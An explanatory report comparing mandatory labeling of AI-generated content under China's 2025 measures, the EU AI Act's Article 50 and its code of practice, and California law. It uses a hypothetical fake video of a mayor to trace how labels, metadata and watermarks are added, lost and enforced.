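# Mandatory labeling of AI-generated content in China, the European Union and elsewhere

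## How AI-generated content is labeled

Labeling AI-generated content means attaching information to text, images, audio or video to show that an artificial intelligence system made or altered it. The information may be a notice that people can see or hear, a signal that only software can detect, or both. China has required labeling since 1 September 2025, and the European Union and California have required it since 2 August 2026. In the EU, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. India, South Korea and Vietnam have also adopted labeling rules.

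In 2023 and 2024, large AI companies and platforms pledged to tag AI content so that social media sites could label it. But when Indicator, a publication on online deception, later posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos to five platforms, much of the material went unlabeled. By then, binding laws were replacing these pledges. The EU and California passed their acts in 2024, and China issued its measures in March 2025.

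A private person could use a commercial AI generator to make a fake 30-second video in which a real mayor appears to admit taking a bribe, then download it and upload it to a large platform. Whether viewers learn where the video came from would depend on the company behind the generator, what happens to the file, the platform and how much attention the viewers pay.

### Visible labels and hidden marks

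A visible label is a notice that a person can see or hear without any tool, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a video. A hidden mark is a signal in the file or the content that software can read but people usually do not notice. China's mandatory standard GB 45438-2025, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, uses visible labels mainly to inform the public and hidden marks mainly to record how the content was made.

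Under the EU's AI Act, a professional who publishes a deepfake (AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic) must label it visibly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) rule out relying on a hidden mark to meet this requirement, because viewers would need a tool or an extra step to find it.

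Lawmakers have chosen different words for the same things:

| Plain term | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Explicit label | Label | Manifest disclosure |
| Hidden mark | Implicit label | Machine-readable marking | Latent disclosure |
| Provider (makes or offers the generator) | Generation and synthesis service provider | Provider | Covered provider (more than 1 million monthly visitors or users) |
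| Person or body using the generator | User | Deployer, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional | User |
| Platform (distributes what others upload) | Content dissemination service provider | Online platform | Large online platform (more than 2 million monthly users) |

The terms "manifest" and "latent" come from California's AI Transparency Act, as amended by the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025). "Manifest" means easily perceived, understood or recognized by a natural person, and "latent" means present but not manifest. The EU's term "deployer" covers companies, public bodies and professionals who use an AI system under their own authority, but not the private person who uploaded the mayor's video.

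### What each technique can show

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as the date and camera model in a photo file. The Chinese standard prescribes a metadata field whose name includes "AIGC". It holds a code (1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly AI-generated, 3 for suspected), the provider's name or code, a number for the item, and the same details for the platform. Google, Meta and Apple use a comparable international field, Digital Source Type, according to *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements* by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. Metadata is easy to write and read, but it shows only what the last program to write the field put there. Anyone can edit it, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026). Copying or re-uploading a file can also wipe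 the metadata, so a file with an empty field may still be AI-generated.

Signed metadata adds a cryptographic signature that becomes invalid if anyone alters the record. The main standard is C2PA, known to the public as Content Credentials. A valid signature shows who vouches for the record, but not whether the signer was honest, so trust in the content still depends on trust in the signer, as Young and colleagues stress. Signing also doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole record before posting. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) argue in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that to deter deletion, platforms would have to treat a missing record as grounds for suspicion, which is fair only if practically all content carries one, including ordinary camera footage.

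A watermark is a statistical or pixel-level signal in the content itself, so it can survive a re-save that wipes the metadata. A signature, by contrast, should break when someone alters the content. Most AI watermarks are added while the system generates the content. Google watermarks all of its AI-generated imagery, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025), the company's description of its system. A matching detector calculates how probable the observed pattern would be if the content had no watermark. The operator then picks a cutoff, which determines the false positive rate, the share of unmarked items wrongly flagged. At a rate of one in 10,000, a platform that checked 10 million unmarked videos would wrongly flag about 1,000.

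*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) explains that some watermarks can only be detected as present or absent, while others also carry data such as the provider's name or the time of generation. Images, audio and video leave more room for a watermark than text does. The main limit of watermarking is that it needs the provider's cooperation. A negative result on the mayor's video would mean only that the detector did not find its own company's watermark. The video could still have come from a different generator, or from the same one and then been heavily edited.

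Fingerprinting identifies AI-generated content without marking the file, so an uploader has nothing to strip. The provider computes a short code, called a hash, from each output, stores it in a registry, and later checks suspect files against the registry. With "soft" hashes, similar files get similar codes, so a compressed copy of the mayor's video could still match. However, a registry covers only the outputs of companies that contribute to it, and approximate matches can be wrong. Young and colleagues judge fingerprinting too costly at scale and too uncertain for automatic verdicts, but useful to investigators who examine a file by hand.

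Forensic detectors guess whether content is AI-generated from its style or from flaws that generators leave behind, rather than from a deliberate mark. They are the only one of these tools that works without the provider's help, for example on the output of a model that somebody runs at home. Their inherent weakness is that developers train generators to produce content that is statistically indistinguishable from human work. Susser and colleagues note that a limit on false positives can often be guaranteed for watermark detectors but is hard to guarantee for forensic ones. Even a correct guess would not establish which system made the content.

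The EU requires marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. IPTC (2026) judges that no existing technique meets all four criteria. The EU's voluntary code of practice therefore combines signed metadata with watermarks and leaves fingerprinting optional. China chose a cheaper design that requires metadata but makes watermarks optional. According to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, a senior official at the country's internet regulator said this choice was based on what most platforms can do and afford.

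### From generator to viewer

The mayor's video can lose its label at four points, the first of which is the generator. In China, the provider must put text at the edge or corner of the opening frame for at least two seconds. The text must be at least 5% as tall as the frame's shortest side, or 54 pixels on a standard high-definition video. But Article 9 of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), available in translation from the policy database AGORA, lets the provider supply a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one. The service agreement must spell out the user's own duty to label, and the provider must keep logs for at least six months. In California, the provider must embed a hidden mark but only has to offer a visible label as an option, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*. The EU also requires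 providers to add a hidden mark, but leaves the visible label to deployers. A person can therefore get the video without a visible notice under any of the three regimes, and may get it with no mark at all from a non-compliant generator.

Editing a video can remove its labels. Cutting the first two seconds removes the minimum label required in China, and cropping removes a notice in the corner. Converting the video or recording it off a screen can discard the metadata and any signature on it. A watermark may remain, depending on how much the editing changed the video. Chinese law forbids malicious removal, but once a mark is gone, the platform can no longer detect it.

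The three regimes differ most at upload. China requires the uploader to declare that the video is AI-made and the platform to check the metadata. If the platform finds the hidden mark, it adds a notice that the content is AI-generated. If it has only the uploader's declaration, the notice says that the content may be AI-generated, and if it has only other traces, such as a leftover visible label, that the content is suspected to be AI-generated.

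In the EU, the AI Act does not require anyone to put a visible label on this video. The European Commission says the Act does not cover people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. A paid campaign consultant who made the same video would have to label it. The Commission also holds that a platform that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer, and it encourages but does not require such platforms to preserve marks and pass the information on. The Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and prominently marking deceptive media is one of the measures they may choose.

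California does not require uploaders to label AI-generated content. From 1 January 2027, large platforms there must detect provenance data (information about a file's origin and edits) that follows widely adopted standards, show users that it exists, and not knowingly remove it. Until then, platforms can largely decide for themselves whether to act on a hidden mark, and some rarely do. In Indicator's test, Instagram labeled 15 of 105 synthetic images.

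Last, viewers may not see a label even when a video has one. Two seconds of text in a corner are easy to miss, and a spoken notice is useless to someone watching with the sound off. California will let platforms meet part of their duty with a link to the provenance data on another website, which helps only those who click. A notice that the platform displays around the video, rather than in it, is lost when someone downloads the clip and forwards it.

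### Warning, tracing and vouching

Labeling laws have several purposes, and a design that serves one can fail another. The most familiar purpose is to warn viewers, before they believe a video of a mayor confessing, that AI generated it. This requires a label that is visible the first time they watch.

China's metadata best supports tracing who made a video, since it holds the provider's name or code and a unique item number, which investigators could use to consult the provider's own records. The EU's marking duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and the European Commission advises against processing information about the creator for this purpose. California also separates provenance data about the device or system from data that could identify a user, and its platform duties cover only the device or system data.

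Some marks vouch for genuine material instead of warning that content is AI-generated. If a reporter filmed a mayor admitting to a bribe and the mayor dismissed the footage as AI-made, a signed record from the camera, with the device, date and time, would help the reporter. California will require makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders to build in such records from 2028, as far as technically feasible. A vouching mark must be hard to fake, whereas a warning mark must be hard to delete because forgers want to remove it. Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic footage look synthetic or synthetic footage look authentic. For example, someone could add an AI mark to the reporter's genuine recording to discredit it.

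Susser and colleagues suggest that watermarks could also be used to estimate how much AI-made material a platform carries, much as wastewater is tested for disease. A detector too unreliable to establish whether a single video is AI-made may still give a fair estimate for the whole platform.

None of these purposes involves checking facts, and an AI label does not mean that the content is false. The European Commission distinguishes authenticity (whether content is what it purports to be in its source and making) from truthfulness (whether what it depicts is correct), and a label on the mayor's video addresses only authenticity. A properly labeled fake confession may still be unlawful under other rules. If the mayor's office used AI to dub a real speech accurately into another language in the mayor's own voice, the provider would have to mark the result as it would the forged confession,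 because the Commission's list of changes that require marking includes synthetic speech in a specific person's voice. Ordinary phone footage of the mayor lying about the city budget would not need an AI label.

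## China: the 2025 labeling measures and their enforcement

China required labels on some synthetic media several years before its current rules. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, traces the duty to provisions on online audio and video that three agencies issued in 2019. Article 11 of those provisions required a "prominent" label on non-authentic audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality, but did not define "prominent". It also banned using these techniques for fake news.

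Later rules covered more parties and more media. Provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, required platforms that found unlabeled synthetic content to label it before distributing it further. The deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, extended labeling to text, images and virtual scenes. They also introduced the division China still uses between hidden marks, required on all synthetic content, and visible labels, required where the public might be confused. Interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. None of these rules specified how large a label had to be or what a hidden mark had to contain.

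Videos with a cloned voice of Lei Jun, chief executive of the electronics company Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views around the October 2024 holiday, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. An AI-made image of a child under rubble spread after an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content. The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 came out at the same time, and both took effect on 1 September 2025. They supply the details missing from the earlier provisions, which remain in force.

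### What generators must do

The Measures have 14 articles. Article 2 limits them to online services covered by the earlier provisions, and Article 4 requires a visible label where a service could confuse or mislead the public. The Standardization Administration of China's standard, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), lists typical cases: chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, voice cloning, face swaps, and image, music and video generation. The list ends with a catch-all for other services that generate content or change it significantly. OCPL notes that the rules do not clearly define what counts as confusing, but the list is broad enough to cover nearly all generators available to the public.

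The wording of a label must mention both AI and generation or synthesis. Its form depends on the medium:

| Medium | Form of the visible label | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words such as "AI-generated", or a small "AI" mark | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Image | Words at least 5% as tall as the shortest side | Edge or corner |
| Audio | A spoken notice at normal speed, or a rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle |
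| Video | Words at least 5% as tall as the shortest side, for at least two seconds | Edge or corner of the opening frame; later frames optional |
| Virtual scene | Words at least 5% as tall as the shortest side | Edge or corner of the opening view; later views optional |
| Chat interface | Words that stay on screen | Next to the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen |

The audio rhythm is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, wrote in a February 2026 article translated by Geopolitechs that the rhythm was chosen because some clips are too short for a spoken notice. However, a listener who has never heard of the rhythm will not know that it is a label. Yu also wrote that the small "AI" mark for text, modeled on the "TM" sign for trademarks, disturbs reading less than a sentence would.

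If a service lets people download, copy or export its output, the file must contain the visible label too.

Article 5 requires a hidden mark, the "AIGC" metadata, in every generated file, whether or not the content could confuse anyone. The generating service enters its name and item number in the platform's fields as well as its own, and a platform later replaces the entries in the platform's fields. The standard allows only one such record per file. According to Yu, the record keeps only the last platform because a full distribution history would raise storage and processing costs. Investigators who open a widely shared file can therefore see which service generated it and which platform handled it last, but not the platforms in between.

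The record also has two reserved fields, where a provider or platform may store a digital signature or other security information. Using them is optional, so a file can comply with the standard even if anyone can rewrite its metadata.

Hidden marks in text are optional, like watermarks. In a question-and-answer document published with the Measures, the CAC called them technically difficult or potentially costly for companies. A document file can hold metadata, but a paragraph that someone copies from a chatbot into a social media post carries none. If the person also deletes the words "AI-generated", the post contains nothing that the Measures require a platform to read.

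### What platforms, app stores and users must do

Under Article 6, platforms classify content as "confirmed" AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, "possible" if only the uploader does, and "suspected" if the platform finds only other traces of AI generation. The platform must display the matching notice and record the classification in the metadata, along with its own name or code and an item number, so that the next platform can read them.

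It is less clear how hard a platform must look for traces. OCPL reads Article 6 as a duty to detect AI content actively. Yu writes that detection is not mandatory, because many platforms lack the ability, and that the system relies on uploaders' declarations and whatever traces the platforms identify. The text of the article supports either reading, since it sets out what a platform must do once it has detected something. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for detection. The CAC has published guidance on the subject, which OCPL describes as non-binding and vague.

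Article 7 requires app stores to ask each developer whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, to check the app's labeling materials before listing it.

Article 10 requires users who publish AI-generated content to declare it and to use the platform's labeling function. According to the CAC, users who obtained a copy without a visible label under Article 9 must add one before publishing it. Such a copy still contains the metadata. Article 10 also forbids any person or organization from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing a label, or supplying tools for doing so. Losing the metadata by converting a file for ordinary reasons is presumably not malicious. A further clause bans improper labeling that harms other people's rights, which would cover adding an AI label to a reporter's genuine recording to discredit it.

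In May 2026 the CAC made the declaration harder to skip for short videos by requiring platforms to make users choose one of six tags before posting. CCTV News's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, lists the tags as fictional dramatization, AI-generated content, marketing, repost, personal opinion and "no label needed". The last is for recordings of real life, and viewers do not see it. When the broadcaster's reporters tested 12 platforms almost a month later, ten required users to choose a tag. JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao still let users post with one tap.

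The Measures contain no fines. Article 13 leaves punishment to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities, which act under other laws and regulations.

### The mayor's video under Chinese rules

Suppose someone makes the fake confession with a Chinese generator and posts it on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese short-video app. The generator has to put a notice on the opening frame and a record in the file's metadata. The service may supply a copy without the visible notice if the user asks for one, but it must log the transaction and leave the metadata in place. If the user posted that copy unaltered, Douyin would add a notice stating outright that the video is AI-generated.

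A maker who wants people to believe the confession will probably record it off a screen first, which removes the metadata, and then choose "no label needed". Douyin then has to rely on its own detection tools. If they find traces of AI generation, Douyin tells viewers that the video is suspected to be AI-generated; otherwise, it looks like ordinary footage. The maker has broken Article 10 twice, by removing the metadata and by not declaring that the video is AI-generated, but this doesn't help the mayor until somebody notices.

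AI-generated content can break other laws even if it keeps its label. *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes 14 cases of online rumors about businesses that the cybersecurity arm of the Ministry of Public Security published in August 2026. In one, a man in Guangxi used AI to make fake videos of a car crash and of the head of a company to attract followers. The police objected to the damage to the companies' reputations, which a label would not necessarily have prevented. Most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

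In another case, a man in Jiangsu told the opposite lie, claiming among other things that a company's official video of a drifting car was AI-generated. A mayor who dismissed a reporter's genuine recording as a deepfake would be doing much the same thing, though the police might not treat a mayor the same way.

### Enforcement since 2025

The CAC enforces labeling mainly through campaigns, most of which target several kinds of AI misuse at once. The first began in April 2025 as part of the regulator's "Clear and Bright" series, and its opening phase ended before the Measures applied. Xiong's *The Label Mandate* reports that by June authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items and penalized about 3,700 accounts. It also reports that Zhejiang province alone intercepted more than 25 million items, about 26 times the national figure, so the two numbers must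 measure different things.

On 25 November 2025, with the Measures in force, the CAC announced warnings, correction orders and app-store removals against the companies behind apps over missing labels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025). MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) notes that the regulator referred only to "a batch of" apps.

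Regulators next targeted individual accounts. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports that by mid-February 2026 they had penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. Of all the official counts, this one is the most closely connected to labeling, because the campaign was directed at AI content published without a label. However, the violations included invented incidents and impersonation of public figures, which would be illegal even with a label.

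On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that three ByteDance services, the apps Jianying and Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI, had not implemented the labeling requirements. Reuters reported that the authorities had summoned and warned the operators, ordered corrections and penalized those responsible, without giving details. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law and the interim measures on generative AI as well as the labeling rules, which is how Article 13 works in practice. Without a published amount, outsiders cannot judge whether the penalties cost ByteDance any money.

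Separate figures for the short-video tagging rule came out in July. *短视频内容标注不规范？* (Cui, 2026), in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reported that in about two months the main platforms had removed more than 241,000 videos, acted against over 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added tags 1.275 million times. These figures cover all the compulsory tags. The accounts that the CAC named had posted staged dramas without saying they were staged, such as one about a single father who delivers meals with his child, and the CAC did not accuse them of using AI.

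The largest count came on 2 September 2026, when Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that a nationwide campaign had removed over 5.61 million items and led to action against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign covered false information, violent and vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. Xinhua does not say how many of the items lacked a label.

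### How much content carries a label

Yu's article makes the regulator's case most fully. He wrote that four months after the rules took effect, generators such as Doubao and DeepSeek had labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content and given users over a billion files containing labels. Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu, Weibo and other platforms had added notices to more than 220 million items. He argued that this had left noticeably less room for disinformation, and that labels were helping courts identify forged evidence and online shops resist refund fraud. In a survey one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels helped them recognize AI content.

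The figures show that labeling happens on a very large scale. They do not give the label coverage, meaning the share of AI-generated items in circulation that carry a visible label, because they count only labeled items. There is also no obvious total to compare them with. The 150 billion pieces presumably include many chatbot answers that nobody posted. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) puts the number of AI-generated audio and video clips produced in 2025 at more than 2 billion, but that covers a full year, leaves out images and text, and does not separate clips that people uploaded from clips they kept. The survey is weak because it came from the secretariat of the committee that wrote the practical guidance for the rules, and because it recorded people's impressions, not whether they could tell labeled from unlabeled content.

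Removal counts don't measure compliance well either. They can rise because violations increase, detection improves or the regulator starts a campaign. They are also small relative to the volume of uploads. OCPL puts video uploads on the Chinese internet at more than 130 million a day. Even if all 543,000 items removed in the February action had been videos, they would equal about 0.4% of one day's uploads.

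The independent evidence in OCPL's study consists of spot checks. In February 2026, a researcher from ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, found many unlabeled AI-generated videos on Xiaohongshu. Qian found many more there and on WeChat's video channels in early June, after another campaign had begun. Neither check measured what share of AI-generated videos lacked labels. Both also relied on the viewer recognizing videos as artificial, so they would have missed the most convincing fakes.

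Commercial incentives help explain the gaps. OCPL reports that ByteDance's Jimeng AI, one of the three services penalized in April, put a visible watermark on free users' output and gave paying subscribers clean files. Article 9 permits clean copies and does not regulate their price. The overseas version of ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 adds no visible watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible labels for a fee, and the code-sharing site GitHub hosts free tools for the same purpose.

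Once the marks are gone, platforms depend on forensic detectors and human reviewers. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors identified 91% of fully AI-generated images but only 55% of images that AI had partly altered. A real photograph of the mayor with an envelope of cash added to his hand would be in the second group.

Detectors also flag human work. Users of Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain that platforms mistake their own writing for AI output, and some digital artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove that they don't use AI. One such dispute reached the Beijing Internet Court. Fei (2026) reported the case for China National Radio in November, in *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释” 法院判决*. The platform's algorithm had classified an original text by a user surnamed Tang as unlabeled AI content. The platform hid the text, suspended Tang's right to post and rejected an appeal. In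 court, it argued that it did not have to explain its detection method because the method was a trade secret.

The court disagreed. It accepted that platforms may check for AI-generated content but held that they need a reasonable basis for a penalty. Tang had written the text on the spot, so it was unrealistic to demand drafts as proof. The platform alone controlled the algorithm and its results, so it had to explain the decision. The court ordered it to restore the text and delete the violation from its records. The ruling gives platforms a reason to be careful about flagging, but the CAC punishes them in its campaigns for flagging too little, and a platform with a mediocre detector cannot satisfy both the court and the CAC.

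Qian concludes from this record that compliance in China is a matter of degree. She argues that regulators try to keep violations within a tolerable range rather than expecting every AI-generated item to carry a label, and that recurring campaigns remind companies and users that they are being watched. Within that range, each platform follows its own interests. Xiaohongshu dealt with more than a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI, which Qian considers well beyond what the state required. She thinks it did so because automated accounts threaten the personal exchanges that attract people to the app. A platform that earns its money from the volume of traffic may have less reason to act.

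Yu's article is compatible with this view. He describes the next stage as a move from "basic implementation" to "comprehensive and standardized implementation", and reserves strict treatment for platforms that repeatedly refuse to correct problems. But a tolerable range is of little use without a required detection rate or a published estimate of label coverage, because neither the public nor a platform's own lawyers can tell how much unlabeled content is allowed or whether current practice exceeds that limit.

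### Traceable marks and control of speech

A record that shows viewers how a video was made can also help the state find out who made it. The objection that this strengthens control over speech has a clear basis in the text. Article 12 directs service providers to share label information more actively to help fight illegal and criminal activity. Article 9 requires logs when a user obtains a copy without a visible label. AGORA's English translation mentions only "relevant logs", but the Chinese text, which Geopolitechs prints alongside its own translation, specifies that the logs include information about the recipient. Officials are open about this purpose. The CAC lists "who generated it" among the questions that the Measures should answer, and Xinhua describes the metadata as a way to trace responsibility.

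The provider's records may link a file's item number to an account, and the account often identifies a person. In another case from the Beijing Internet Court, a user lost a suit over the suspension of an account he had lent to someone else, because he had registered it and verified his identity. Investigators could use the same links to trace the forged confession to a criminal, or an obviously satirical clip about a mayor to its author.

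Which of the two the authorities pursue depends on what they consider harmful, which includes much more than deception. In January 2026 the broadcasting regulator ran a campaign against AI-altered videos that reworked classic television dramas, historical subjects and portrayals of revolutionary figures. Seven platforms removed about 4,871 videos within a week, by Xiong's count. The regulator objected to how the videos treated their subjects, so accurate labels would probably not have prevented their removal.

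A reasonable reply is that the metadata contains company names and item numbers, not people's names. Chinese platforms can already identify many uploaders through their verified accounts, so the mark adds little to what the state can learn about someone who posts under their own account. Victims of fraud and impersonation also have a legitimate interest in finding the person responsible, which a warning label does not help them do.

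The files contain no names, as the reply notes, but the logs make up for this. The marks make it possible to trace content past the uploader to whoever generated it, even if that person gave it to a friend to post. A careful forger can remove the record with a screen recording, while people who see no reason to hide leave it in place. Tracing through metadata therefore works best against the people who took the fewest precautions, and serious fraudsters are probably rare among them. Nor is tracing needed to warn viewers, since the EU's marking duty does not require the maker's identity.

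## The European Union: Article 50 of the AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives labeling duties to two parties, the provider of an AI system and the deployer who uses it professionally, while China gives them to generators, platforms, app stores and uploaders. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated output so that software can detect it. Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell people when they publish a deepfake or an AI-written text meant to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Other parts of the article cover chatbots, whose users must be told they are dealing with AI, and systems that infer emotions or sort people by biometric data.

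The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so two other documents supply it. The first is a code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, which companies can choose whether to sign. According to the European Commission, six independent experts wrote it with input from more than 187 participants in industry, universities, civil society and government. The second is the Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026, which interpret the whole article, including who counts as a deployer. The guidelines are not binding either, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

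### What providers must mark

Providers must put a machine-readable mark in their output and give people a way to detect it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a mark without a detector is a violation. The duty covers audio, images, video and text, even if only part of the content is synthetic. Companies outside the EU must comply if they offer their system in the EU or if people use its output there. They do not have to comply just because a file happens to end up in Europe.

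A system does not have to mark its output if it only assists with standard editing, if it leaves the substance of the user's material unchanged, or if the law authorizes it for fighting crime. The guidelines treat spelling correction, translation, noise reduction and the blurring of faces as minor edits. Summaries, face swaps and the insertion or removal of people in a way that changes the meaning all need a mark. For example, a tool that only brightens a photo of a mayor at dinner with a building contractor does not have to mark it, but a tool that removes the contractor does.

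This distinction is hard to automate because it depends on the meaning of the edit. The software performs the same operation whether it removes a lamp post, which is a cosmetic change, or the contractor, which is not. A provider can try to tell such cases apart, or it can mark every edited image, which would put an AI mark on many ordinary photographs.

The guidelines also exclude computer code, captions, data that passes only between machines and, under certain conditions, technical documents that stay inside a company. Open-source AI systems are not exempt, but Article 50 applies to complete systems rather than to the models inside them. Someone who publishes only a model, with no application around it, has no marking duty, although the Commission encourages model developers to build marks in. A forger able to run such a model at home could make the mayor's video without any company having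 been required to mark it.

### What deployers must disclose

The legal definition of a deepfake covers content that resembles existing people, objects, places, animals or events, and the Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. An AI image that makes a product look better than it is can be a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot. The test is whether the content could mislead the people likely to see it, regardless of the deployer's intentions. Misleading only the children or older people among them may be enough.

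If a work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, the deployer must still disclose the deepfake but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work, for example in the credits or on an entrance ticket. A satirical clip of a mayor bathing in banknotes would probably qualify. A realistic fake confession would not qualify just because its maker meant it as satire, since the guidelines exclude content whose nature is unclear to the audience. The full rule applies to works that are both creative and informative.

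The rule for text covers only what a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters such as politics, health or consumer safety. The guidelines' examples include an AI summary on a newspaper's website of an article about a town council decision. A news summary that a chatbot shows to a single user does not count as published. The deployer can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must include at least a fact check. The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

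The editorial exception covers text but not images, audio or video. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article about the mayor without a label once an editor has checked it, but it must label a realistic AI-made picture of him regardless of who approved it.

### Dates, fines and supervisors

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the Act through a law called the AI Omnibus, which gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Generators launched after 2 August had to mark their output from launch, and deployers got no extra time.

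Content from before August does not need a label retroactively. The guidelines date deepfakes by when they were made and text by when it was published. Read literally, they would let a campaign make a fake video of the mayor in July and release it unlabeled in October, while an unreviewed AI article written in July and published in October would need a label.

Businesses had little time to study these interpretations. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the guidelines came out less than two weeks before the duties began. Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, another law firm's briefing, says many deployers had waited for them before choosing an approach. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after their formal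 adoption in all language versions. By 5 November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

Violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €20 million risks a fine of at most €600,000. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000.

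The Commission's AI Office supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model. Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which supervise other providers and most deployers. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. If a paid consultant published the mayor's video without a label, the case would go to a national authority. Anyone can file a complaint, so the mayor could report the video without waiting for an authority to find it.

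### Two layers of marking

The code that the European Commission published in June requires two layers of marking for images, audio, video and text in document files such as PDFs, as long as no single technique meets the legal standard. The first layer is metadata stating that AI generated or altered the content, with a digital signature and, where the system has access to the time, a timestamp. The second is an imperceptible watermark. Signatories can use an alternative, even a single technique, if they can prove that it performs at least as well.

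One layer of marking is enough in two cases. A product such as a car's navigation system can rely on metadata alone if its output cannot leave the product. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, cannot carry metadata, so the provider only has to watermark it. Text shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 150 words of English, needs no mark because current watermarking methods are too unreliable at that length. This exempts a fake two-sentence quotation, for example. The code's drafters expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

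Signatories also promise to preserve, as far as technically feasible, the metadata in files that users feed into their systems. If someone made the mayor's video with one company's generator and then changed the background with another signatory's editing tool, the second company should keep the first company's record. Signatories must forbid users from deliberately removing metadata, though for open-source systems a notice in the documentation is enough. They also agree not to offer or advertise tools whose purpose is to defeat the marks.

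### Free detectors and four ways to connect them

Each signatory must provide a free detector for every type of mark it uses. Signatories with fewer than one million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but they may never charge authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society groups. Where feasible, the detector must indicate whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. The signatory must delete the file after checking it. Users can request a signed result with a timestamp and a hash of the file. The mayor could attach this result to a complaint, and the authority could use the hash to confirm that it referred to the same video.

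As an exception, the code lets companies limit detectors for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, because the results can be misleading. An ordinary reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote a post may therefore have no way to check.

Free detectors are also of limited use to someone who does not know which company's detector to try. Signed metadata already has a common standard, but watermarks do not. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together in at least one of four ways:

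- a standard interface through which one tool can send a file to several companies' detectors and interpret the answers
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories and open to any other signatory
- another method that achieves comparable results

A signpost would lead a reporter checking the mayor's video directly to the right detector, but only if editing hadn't removed it. A standard interface could work without a signpost, but the reporter would have to make more queries. Since each company has to implement only one option, the reporter may still need more than one tool after February. Under the code, companies are asked to cooperate on fuller standards, but no date is set for them.

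### The EU icons

Deployers who sign the code can label deepfakes with a free EU icon or with an equivalent label built around the capital letters "AI". The icon has three versions: "AI generated" for fully synthetic content, "AI modified" for partly altered content, and a basic "AI" to which deployers can add their own text or an interactive layer.

The wording is based on user tests in several member states. Participants noticed all the designs, but those with an explicit word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. The code does not give the number of participants or the size of the difference, but says the full study will follow. The tests also covered perceived authenticity and trust, but the code does not report those results separately. They would matter most to the mayor, who needs viewers to doubt the confession as well as notice the icon.

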